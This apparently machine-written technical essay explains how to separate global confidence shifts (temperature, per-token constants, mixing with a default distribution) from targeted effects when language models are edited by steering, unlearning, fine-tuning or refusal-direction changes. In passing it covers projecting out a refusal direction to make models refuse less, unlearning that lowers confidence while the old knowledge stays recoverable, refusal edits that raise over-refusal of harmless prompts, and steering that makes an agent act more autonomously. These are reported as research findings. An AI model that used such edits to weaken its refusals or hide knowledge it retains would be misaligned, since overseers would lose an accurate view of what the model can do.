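# Separating global confidence changes from targeted behavior change in model edits

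## Model edits and the problem of knowing what they changed

A model edit is a change to a trained language model's weights, its internal activations, or the procedure that picks its words, made to alter the model's behavior. Developers edit models to remove dangerous knowledge, shift their tone, teach them a skill, or make them refuse more or fewer requests. The behavior a developer wants to change is called the target behavior, and developers usually judge an edit by measuring that behavior before and after.

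An edit can improve a model's score by changing only the target behavior. It can also do so through a broader change that affects the target behavior too, such as raising or lowering the model's confidence on everything or making "yes" more likely whatever the question. Telling these cases apart requires a little arithmetic on the model's output, because the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

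### From logits to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that all the numbers are positive and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". For "all" the softmax gives

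e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^−0.5) = 3.32 / 7.49 = .44,

and the other three words get .33, .15 and .08.

Adding the same number to all four logits doesn't change any probability, so only the differences between them matter here. The logit difference between two tokens is one logit minus the other, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For "all" and "that" it is 1.2 − (−0.5) = 1.7, so "all" is e^1.7, or about 5.5, times as likely as "that". Researchers often use this measure for yes/no questions because it doesn't depend on the logits of any other tokens.

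Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 10, the gap between "all" and "that" shrinks from 1.7 to 0.17, and the four probabilities become .27, .26, .24 and .23. The probability of "that", the least likely word, nearly triples, but the order of the words stays the same. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps. At 0.5, "all" rises to .59 and "that" falls to .02.

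Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. To compute it in bits, multiply each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and add up the results. For the original four words this gives

.44 × 1.17 + .33 × 1.61 + .15 × 2.76 + .08 × 3.63 = 1.75 bits.

Entropy over four words is highest, at 2 bits, when all four are equally likely, and the temperature-10 version is very close to that. High entropy means low confidence. Calibration is a separate property, which describes whether the model is right as often as its probabilities imply.

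The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It multiplies each new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, then sums. Going from the original to temperature 10, that is

.27 × log₂(.27/.44) + .26 × log₂(.26/.33) + .24 × log₂(.24/.15) + .23 × log₂(.23/.08) = 0.23 bits.

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but it does not show what kind of change occurred. A quite different edit, which raises the logit for "that" by 1.45 and leaves the other three unchanged, also gives a KL divergence of 0.23 bits.

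### Four kinds of edit

Activation steering changes the activations, which are the vectors of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer as it processes text. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector. They then added this vector while the model was writing, so that the activation h became h + αv, where v is the vector and α the strength. Developers use steering to change topic, sentiment or a character trait, and they measure how often the desired quality appears in the output. With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, the small model GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. Turner and colleagues also checked that the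 model still predicted unrelated sentences well. This check matters because wider damage to prediction seems hard to avoid. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered eleven models and found that each became worse at predicting ordinary web text, whichever way along the vector they pushed.

Unlearning is meant to make a model lose something it learned in training, such as private data or knowledge useful for building weapons. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gives it two goals: removing the influence of a "forget set" of examples, and keeping the model useful for everything else. A separate "retain set" is used to support and check the second goal. One common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about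 25%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, should not change. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) looks at confidence directly by turning each forgotten fact into yes/no questions and measuring the entropy of the answer, reasoning that a model without the fact should be highly uncertain or say that it does not know. A 50/50 split between yes and no has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99/1 split has only 0.08 bits. In unlearning, then, the developer may want the model to lose confidence, provided that the loss stays within the forget set.

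Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new examples. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of fine-tuning that follow a model's initial training on large bodies of text. In the first, the model learns to follow instructions from examples that pair an instruction with a good response. In the second, it learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked, often through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-reward outputs. The aim may be a new skill or a new manner, and researchers usually measure performance on the trained task and a few general benchmarks. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) followed this practice in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to say which of ten sentences they had tampered with by adding a vector to the model's activations. Average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance,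 to 60.6%. The model's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, and its score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reading, barely changed.

Refusal edits differ from other edits more in their target than in their technique, since a developer can make one by steering or by fine-tuning. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on prompts that call for a refusal. Adding this direction makes a model refuse more, and projecting it out makes the model refuse less. They measured the refusal rate on prompts the model should decline, the over-refusal rate on prompts it should answer, and an overall accuracy that combines the two kinds of prompt. Other edits aim to make models refuse fewer innocent requests that merely sound suspicious.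 *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tunes models for this purpose and measures compliance on such requests alongside performance on safety benchmarks. Its human raters had to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted.

### One score, two explanations

Suppose a developer edits a model to make "that" more likely to follow "So long and thanks for", and its probability rises from .08 to .23. The edit is a success by the obvious measure, but at least two quite different edits produce the same increase.

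| Next word | Before the edit | Every logit divided by 10 | Only the logit of "that" raised, by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | .44 | .27 | .37 |
| the | .33 | .26 | .28 |
| your | .15 | .24 | .12 |
| that | .08 | .23 | .23 |

In one case, the edit has made the model favor "that". In the other, it has made the model less confident about every word, and "that" has become more likely because it started out unlikely and had the most room to rise. The target word's probability looks the same in both cases. Entropy also rises in both, to 2.00 bits in one and 1.90 in the other, because making an unlikely word modestly more likely flattens the distribution too. The two cases differ in the probability of "your", another unlikely word that the edit was supposed to leave alone. It rises when the model loses confidence in general and falls when only "that" has become more likely.

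The same ambiguity appears in experiments. Hahami and colleagues added concept vectors to the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. The logit of "Yes" rose relative to that of "No", suggesting detection, but it rose by the same amount when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, leaving no additional shift to attribute to detection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a more selective effect. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by as much as 39.1 percentage points on questions about the injection, but by less than 0.2 points on questions with an obvious answer. However, some confusing questions shifted more than the ones about introspection, so the evidence for a targeted change is weaker than those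 two figures suggest.

A change in confidence alone can also look like a change of policy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 27B could decline to answer questions and was steered between low and high confidence. It declined 66.5% of the time at one extreme and 7.0% at the other. Someone who saw only those percentages might well conclude that the edit had changed the model's caution or its willingness to help. However, the steering vector came from the margin between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so some of its effect on abstention was probably direct.

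An edit that seems to change the target behavior may instead have changed general confidence or something else, such as the model's preference for a particular answer letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors to change a model's judgment of whether an action is taboo, normal or expected, with the letters A, B and C standing for the three answers. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If the vectors had carried the judgment, the model's preference should have followed the meaning to its new letter. When they rotated the letters one place, the score still moved 3.00 log-likelihood units toward the old letter, and it moved 0.33 units away from the intended meaning. On another dataset the vectors did follow the meaning, so developers have to test for this failure case by case.

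One harm of misreading an edit is crediting it with precision it lacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, applied several unlearning methods to the model Zephyr-7B, including gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Gradient ascent cut the average WMDP score from 54.5% to 24.5%, almost exactly the ideal, but it also cut MMLU from 60.8% to 24.3%. The model could no longer answer multiple-choice questions of any kind, not just those on hazardous biology. The method that Wang and colleagues propose was far more selective, leaving WMDP at 35.4% and MMLU at 48.7%, but a ranking on WMDP alone would put it well behind gradient ascent. Refusal edits can be misread in the same way. Joad and colleagues steered along 11 different refusal directions, and all of them increased refusal of harmless prompts along with refusal of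 harmful ones.

The second harm is to prompts that nobody tested. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward one behavior at a time and had another model score the output on 67 behaviors. On average, steering one behavior significantly changed between 22 and 33 of the other 66, depending on the model. One shared pattern, running roughly from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in these effects. One broad shift therefore explains much of what looks like a long list of separate side effects. Developers rarely see this shift because they tend to check a few hand-picked metrics, and only after steering.

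An unchanged benchmark score does not rule out a global change in confidence. Dividing every logit by the same number greater than one flattens the whole distribution but never changes which answer ranks first, so a test that counts only the top-ranked answer would give exactly the same score. The change would appear when the model generates text by sampling from its probabilities, and it would be largest on prompts where many unlikely continuations each became slightly more likely.

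## Three kinds of global change and what remains after them

A change is global if applying one simple rule to every prompt would reproduce it. Three such rules matter here: dividing all the logits by the same number, adding a constant to the logit of one token, and mixing the model's output with a fixed default distribution.

The table shows each rule applied to a prompt with four possible next tokens, A to D, whose original logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each rule is just strong enough to raise D, the least likely token, from 0.6% to 5.2%. The default distribution in the last row is 30% A, 15% B, 8% C and 47% D, as if D were a very common word such as "the".

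| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Logit difference, A minus D | KL divergence from the original (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.68 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Every logit divided by 2 | 63.1% | 23.2% | 8.5% | 5.2% | 1.43 | 2.50 | 0.32 |
| 2.24 added to the logit of D | 82.2% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 5.2% | 0.90 | 2.76 | 0.10 |
| Default mixed in at 10% | 80.6% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 0.96 | 2.74 | 0.10 |

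### Dividing every logit

Scaling replaces each logit z_i with z_i/T. The difference between two logits becomes (z_i − z_j)/T, which is smaller when T is above 1 but never changes sign, so the ranking stays the same. For D the arithmetic is

T = 1: e^0 / (e^5 + e^3 + e^1 + e^0) = 1 / 172.2 = 0.6%

T = 2: e^0 / (e^2.5 + e^1.5 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 1 / 19.3 = 5.2%.

D becomes nine times as likely but is still the least likely of the four. C becomes about five times as likely and B twice as likely, and all of the added probability comes from A.

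To see why, let β = 1/T and let Z be the sum of the terms e^(βz). Then log p_i = βz_i − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is the probability-weighted average logit, z̄, so log p_i changes at the rate z_i − z̄ with respect to β. Raising T lowers β, which makes every token with a below-average logit more likely. In the example the average is 4.67, so every token except A gains.

The entropy, in natural-log units, is H = log Z − βz̄. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that its derivative is

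dH/dβ = −β Var(z),

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. Entropy therefore rises with temperature on every prompt, unless all the logits are tied. But the size of the rise depends on the prompt. With only two tokens and logits of 20 and 0, doubling the temperature lifts the unlikely one to just 0.005%, which nobody would notice. A perfectly global change can thus look selective, because it visibly alters some prompts and seems to spare others.

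All this holds for one token at a time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) explains that scaling each step is not the same as sharpening the distribution over complete answers. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature at each step can lower the entropy of the sequence.

### Adding a constant to one token

Here the logit of one token, k, goes up by the same amount b on every prompt. This shifts every logit difference that involves k by b and leaves the others unchanged. It also multiplies the odds of k (its probability divided by the total probability of all other tokens) by e^b. The probabilities of the other tokens all shrink by the same factor, so k can overtake them, as D overtakes C in the table, but their order relative to one another stays the same.

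Entropy can go either way. Differentiating it gives

dH/db = p_k(−log p_k − H).

Entropy rises while −log p_k, which measures how surprising the token would be, exceeds the current entropy, and then falls. With two possible answers, the turning point is 50%, so a push toward "yes" makes the model less certain on questions where it leaned toward "no" and more certain where it leaned toward "yes". A developer who averages entropy over a balanced set of questions may therefore see almost no change.

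Adding a constant b to the logit of "yes" flips the answer only on questions where that logit was originally less than b below the logit of "no". Such a constant would explain the equal shifts toward "yes" that Hahami and colleagues measured.

### Mixing in a default distribution

Mixing replaces the output p with (1 − λ)p + λu, where u is the default distribution and λ is its weight. The logit difference between two tokens becomes

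log [((1 − λ)p_i + λu_i) / ((1 − λ)p_j + λu_j)].

Mixing moves the log-probability difference between tokens i and j toward log(u_i/u_j), the difference under the default, rather than shrinking it by a fixed factor or shifting it by a fixed amount. It also gives every token i a probability of at least λu_i, however unlikely the original model made it. That minimum accounts for 4.7 of D's 5.2 percentage points. Two tokens keep their order if the default ranks them the same way, and otherwise they may swap, as C and D do here. The entropy of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the two entropies, so mixing in a default with higher entropy than the original output always raises the output's entropy.

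Two papers give good reason to expect something like this in real networks. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted toward a constant, often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a language model, that guess is the overall frequency of each token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the output of Pythia 410M, a small model, tended to be closer to these frequencies when the model was less confident. They also identified neurons that push the output toward or away from these frequencies, and others that mainly rescale the logits. The next section discusses how an edit might set off these mechanisms.

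The default output can itself express the target concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that under very strong steering, the logits depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. When they steered toward "joy" at a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included words such as "happiness" and "laughter". Such an edit makes the target concept more likely on every prompt by replacing the model's answer with a stock one.

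### Why KL divergence is not enough

Quite different edits can have the same KL divergence, as the previous section showed. In the table, adding a constant to D and mixing in the default both give 0.10 bits.

A second problem is that KL divergence gives little weight to changes among unlikely tokens. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the least KL divergence (from the original distribution to the new one) needed to weaken a preference between two tokens is proportional to their combined probability. In the four-token example, making C and D equally likely can take as little as 0.003 bits, while making A and B equally likely takes at least 0.46 bits. If the target is an unlikely token, as it often is before an edit, a small KL divergence can hide the change that matters. Conversely, multiplying all the logits by an ever larger number preserves every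 ranking, but this KL divergence grows without limit.

This mismatch appeared when they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with two methods meant to preserve the original model's preferences among plausible alternative words. LP-SFT trains the model to match the original probabilities, while SRP-SFT penalizes only reductions in the gaps between the words. On held-out text, LP-SFT had the lower KL divergence (0.049 against 0.075) but reversed more of the original preferences (7.41% against 5.65%).

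Measuring entropy as well helps somewhat. Mattei and Loureiro show that, if there is one clear top token, the distribution with a given entropy that is closest to the original in KL divergence is the original at a different temperature. So in the example no edit could reach 1.43 bits of entropy with a KL divergence below 0.32, and only pure scaling reaches it at 0.32. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model toward a chosen language, accordingly compares its edit with some perturbations of equal KL divergence and others of equal entropy change. Fitting the global change directly is simpler, though.

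### The targeted effect as a residual

Let z_i(x) be the original logit of token i on prompt x, and z′_i(x) the logit after the edit. Write

z′_i(x) = z_i(x)/T + b_i + r_i(x).

The temperature T and the constants b_i must be the same on every prompt. Only differences between logits matter, so one of the constants can be set to zero. A developer chooses the values that bring the original model's outputs as close as possible to the edited model's, for instance by minimizing the average KL divergence between them. The fitted T is the edit's effective temperature. The part of the remainder, r_i(x), that affects the target behavior is the targeted effect.

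*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) had already used this formula, with one temperature and a constant per answer, to correct image classifiers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets out the same rule. With two answers, the formula reduces to Platt scaling, an older method that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes as multiplying a logit by one number and adding another. Those works fit the numbers to correct answers, whereas here they are fitted to match the edited model, whether its answers are right or wrong.

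For yes/no questions, the fit is a straight line. The invented example below lists the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" for five ordinary questions and one target question. The best line through the ordinary questions has T = 2 and b = 1.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit | Predicted by the global fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | −6.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
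| Ordinary 2 | −4.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Ordinary 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary 4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Ordinary 5 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | +0.1 |
| Target | −3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

On the target question, the probability of "yes" rose from 5% to 82%. The global change alone would have raised it to 38%. Of the 4.5-point shift in the logit difference, 2.5 points are global and 2.0 are targeted. If the logit difference after the edit had been −0.4, the probability of "yes" would still have risen from 5% to 40%, but almost none of that rise would have been targeted.

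The fit excludes the target question, which would have pulled the line toward itself. (A later section covers how to choose the ordinary questions well.) A single prompt can't show whether a change is global or targeted. Adding 2.24 to D's logit is global if it happens on every prompt and targeted if it happens only on this one, but the row in the first table is the same in both cases.

T also should not vary freely from prompt to prompt, because it would then absorb selective changes in confidence. It may not need to vary much. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) compares two versions of a model and finds, for each test example, the temperature that brings one version's output closest to the other's. The temperatures averaged about 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so one shared value would have come fairly close.

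The fit captures scaling and constants exactly, but mixing only partly. The frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found add to each logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of that token's frequency. If this effect is equally strong on every prompt, it is a constant for each token and the fit removes it. True mixing leaves a residual, because the probability of token i can't fall below λu_i, even if the original model had almost ruled that token out. A developer who suspects mixing therefore has to include λ in the fit as well.

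### Where "the target moved" goes wrong

The usual case for calling an edit targeted runs as follows:

1. The target score was higher after the edit.
2. The edit caused the rise, as opposed to chance or a different set of prompts.
3. Only a change aimed at the target could have caused it.
4. So the edit is targeted.

A developer can establish the first premise by measurement and the second by running the same prompts many times with and without the edit. But the claim that only a targeted change could have raised the score is false. Every edited row of the four-token table is a counterexample. Collecting more data on the target doesn't help, because it only adds support for the first two premises.

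Broad changes in behavior violate the same premise. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including persistence and care about risk. The persistence vector moved its own measure by 0.52 standard deviations and the risk vector moved its own by 0.40, but both moved the measure of autonomy by 1.29. All five vectors mainly made the model more inclined to act on its own. A temperature and a constant would probably not capture such a shift, so a residual on one trait still needs to be compared with other traits.

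The argument becomes valid if we replace its faulty premise with one that a developer can test, namely that the best-fitting global change does not account for the rise. The developer can then also measure how much of the rise is left unexplained, instead of getting only a yes or no.

### Hard cases

If a developer edits a model to make it less certain, and the edited model has an effective temperature of 2 on every prompt, the edit has succeeded completely even though the residual is zero. I don't think this is a problem for the definition.

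"Targeted" describes how selective an edit is, and an edit can work without being selective. The residual shows whether the edit did more than raise the temperature.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given center and width. On kinds of distribution not used in training, the typical distance between the models' numbers and the correct ones fell by a median factor of two to four. When asked for a random city or animal, the models also spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens. A temperature change could not produce all of these results, although the wider spread looks like flattening, because temperature doesn't change how a model ranks its options. A model that ranks 7 above 3 will do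 so at every temperature, even when the requested distribution makes 3 more likely. The models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before, though some got worse at arithmetic.

A flattening confined to certain topics is harder to classify. For example, an unlearning method might double the temperature on biology questions and change nothing else. A fit to the other topics gives T = 1 and no constants, so the whole flattening remains in the residual. The definition therefore correctly counts the edit as targeted at biology. But a second fit, within biology, gives T = 2 and leaves no residual. The model has lost confidence about biology in general but still ranks the answers in the same order, so anyone who takes the top answer still gets the old knowledge. Developers need both fits to describe an edit like this.

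Models can adjust confidence this selectively. Stolfo and colleagues studied a neuron in GPT-2 Small that raises entropy when a passage repeats. When they capped its activation at the average from the first pass, entropy on the second pass fell by up to 70%.

Many edits probably combine a targeted effect with a global one. The steering theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts that as the strength α increases from zero, the target concept becomes more likely and the error in predicting ordinary text grows roughly with α². Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured a similar split in their fine-tuning experiment. SRP-SFT scored 54.56% on a mathematics test and LP-SFT 49.56%, but SRP-SFT also produced a sharper output. To remove that difference, they multiplied all of LP-SFT's logits by 1.0993 (a temperature of about 0.91), which gave the two models the same average entropy. This raised LP-SFT's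 score to 51.96%, closing 48% of the gap, and the same step closed 45% of the gap on programming tests. Sharpness therefore accounts for nearly half of SRP-SFT's advantage, but not the rest.

As an edit gets stronger, confidence can also keep rising after performance stops improving. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), entropy kept falling as the steering weight rose from 0.5 to 4.0, while performance often leveled off or declined. The paper's likely explanation is that the distribution was "sharpened rather than semantically corrected".

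### Which global rules to allow

The split between global and targeted depends on which rules count as global. In the yes/no example, the targeted effect is 4.5 if no global rule is allowed, 3.5 with a constant alone, 3.0 with a temperature alone and 2.0 with both. A flexible enough rule would reduce it to zero. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compares three rules for a problem with k answers. A temperature has one adjustable number, a separate scale and constant for each answer have 2k, and a full matrix, which lets every new logit depend on every old one, has k(k + 1). For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the matrix would have about 2.5 billion adjustable numbers.

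But there are reasons for this choice. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature is the only linear rule that never changes the top-ranked answer, apart from adding the same amount to every logit. So if a change in confidence means one that leaves the model's choices unchanged, temperature is the only linear option. The constants represent a general tendency to give one answer, which temperature can't. On a standard image dataset, Alexandari and colleagues found that with temperature alone, the average predictions didn't match the true class frequencies, and that adding constants significantly reduced the mismatch.

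The full matrix, by contrast, is too flexible to be a useful global rule. It could raise "happiness" only when "birthday" is also likely, and the residual is supposed to detect that kind of selective behavior. The matrix can also drastically overfit unless it is constrained, as *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* notes. A developer can guard against this by fitting the rule on some ordinary prompts and checking its predictions on others.

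It is sensible to name the rules and report the residual under each. An effect that disappears once the fit includes a temperature was a change in confidence, and one that disappears only when the fit includes the constant was at least partly a readiness to say "yes". In the example, the effect shrinks from 4.5 to 2.0 but remains under both rules, while the ordinary questions are within 0.1 of the line.

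## How an edit inside the network alters overall confidence

A temperature and a set of constants can describe how an edit changed a model's output. An edit inside the network often produces both, because the network rescales its last activation before computing the logits.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, keep a vector of numbers for each token of text. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes its final value as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added.

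A normalization step follows the last layer. LayerNorm, one common version, subtracts the mean of the final activation's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Before any learned weights are applied, the result has a fixed length, which for RMSNorm is the square root of the number of entries, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes. The unembedding matrix then turns this vector into one logit per token. The logits therefore depend on the direction of the final activation but not on its length.

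### Flattening by normalization

Let h be the final activation, d its number of entries, and w_i the row of the unembedding matrix for token i. Leaving out LayerNorm's subtraction and the learned weights, which affect only the details, the logit is

z_i = √d (w_i · h) / ‖h‖.

Suppose an edit adds a vector v that is as long as h and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the sum has length √2 ‖h‖, so the new logit is

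z′_i = √d (w_i · h + w_i · v) / (√2 ‖h‖) = 0.71 z_i + b_i,

where b_i is the part that comes from v. Every original logit difference shrinks to 0.71 of its size, which is what a temperature of 1.41 would do. Each token also gets a constant, b_i. If v pushes all tokens equally, only the flattening remains. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, token A then falls from 86.2% to 75.1% and token D rises from 0.6% to 2.2%, although the edit had nothing to do with either.

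If v is a times as long as h, still at right angles, the temperature is √(1 + a²). The temperature is 1.005 when v is a tenth as long as h, 1.12 when it is half as long, and 2.24 when it is twice as long. The flattening grows with the square of a when a is small, while the constants grow in proportion to a. So only a weak steering vector can push its target tokens with very little loss of confidence elsewhere.

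An edit that shortens the activation has the opposite effect. Projecting a direction out of the final activation, as some refusal edits do at many layers, removes part of its length, and normalization then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for this when they replaced the output of an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, with its output on unrelated text:

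change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution.

S and S′ are the normalization divisors before and after the edit. In the example above, S/S′ is 0.71. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of the tokens where the head mattered most, so the existing logits grew. Even a ratio of 1.02 raises a logit of 15 to 15.3. Other kinds of network behave the same way. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) shows that one very large entry in a video model's activation inflates the divisor and shrinks all the other entries.

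### Where the simple result breaks down

The result is exact only if the edit comes after the last layer, v is orthogonal to the activation on every prompt, and all the activations have the same norm.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector will be very nearly at right angles to any given activation, which is one reason to use random vectors as a baseline. A steering vector may instead point partly along the activation or partly against it. If the steering vector v is as long as the activation h and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the temperature is 1.61. If the cosine is −0.3, the temperature is 1.18. The same edit can therefore flatten the output distribution more for some prompts than for others without any selective mechanism.

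Activation lengths also vary. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured them in seven models and found much more variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. In every model, the lengths varied least after the last layer, so a single temperature should fit best there.

Edits in earlier layers are harder to predict because later layers change their outputs in response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the activation that reaches the final normalization as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of those changes. Some of the changes offset the edit. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the network make up the other 0.3. They found that this "self-repair" varied a lot from token to token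 and sometimes more than made up for the loss. The normalization divisor accounted for perhaps 30% of the self-repair.

Each layer also normalizes its input, which can weaken an edit. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained for layer 24 of a Qwen math model worked less well than those for layer 25. The gap closed when the researchers inserted the vector after layer 25's normalization instead of before it.

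These reactions also allow steering to be selective. A fixed vector added after the last layer gives every prompt the same constants and, if the angles and lengths are similar, the same temperature. A "joy" vector added there would raise the logit of "happiness" as much in a tax form as in a birthday card, which is a global change by the definition in the previous section. To have a targeted effect, the vector generally has to pass through later layers that can treat the two prompts differently.

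### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some networks have components that control confidence through the final normalization. A neuron in a transformer computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Researchers noticed a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 whose vectors were unusually long but barely affected the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably did something useful. They became known as entropy neurons, and in 2024 Stolfo and colleagues worked out how they operate.

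Researchers looked for neurons with long output vectors that changed all token logits by nearly the same amount, and chose six of these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated this with the normalization divisor frozen at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the error only through its direct contribution to the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For the entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

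This happens because the unembedding matrix gives about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream almost no influence on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dimensions. They make the stream longer without favoring any token. As the derivation shows, this only flattens the output distribution. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in models of up to seven billion parameters.

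They also discovered token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly. They studied these in Pythia 410M, whose public training data let them count how often each token occurs. They fixed a neuron's activation at its average, then restored the part of the logits that follows the logarithm of token frequency. For five neurons, restoring this part removed a substantial part of the effect of fixing the activation. One of the neurons they examined lowers confidence by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones. The model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

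Later work has largely confirmed the role of normalization. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. Removing certain features in the low-influence dimensions changed entropy far more than removing random features did, and freezing the normalization divisor reduced the change. Other features in those dimensions had almost no effect on entropy.

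In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisors in GPT-2's LayerNorm with fixed numbers and fine-tuned the model to adapt. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect. Average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model became overconfident. They suspect that the loss of these neurons explains only part of these changes.

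However, entropy neurons can also change how a model ranks tokens, which changing the temperature cannot do. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked them to complete the same sentence again. They then switched off 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5. Of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor the model's stored knowledge, 2.5% changed to a copy of the false statement, compared with an average of 0.3% for 100 random sets of neurons. In Llama-3-8B the figure was 6.2%. The models always gave their top-ranked token, so switching off the neurons must have changed some rankings.

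It is less clear how much these neurons contribute to the effects of fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the resulting differences in confidence. But a neuron can become more or less active even if its output weights don't change. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with its normalization intact. The same three neurons remained the strongest, but their effect shrank, probably because of the training settings. As for token frequency, *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that models handle rare tokens using many distributed neurons rather than a separate module.

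An edit could affect confidence through these neurons by writing to the low-influence dimensions directly or by changing the signals that activate the neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found such signals in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads in layers 5 and 6 detect repeated text. Disabling these heads brought the activity of one entropy neuron in the last layer close to its level before the repetition began. A steering vector in a middle layer might also change the neuron's activity, though the experiment disabled heads and did not test steering.

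### How steering strength changes the output

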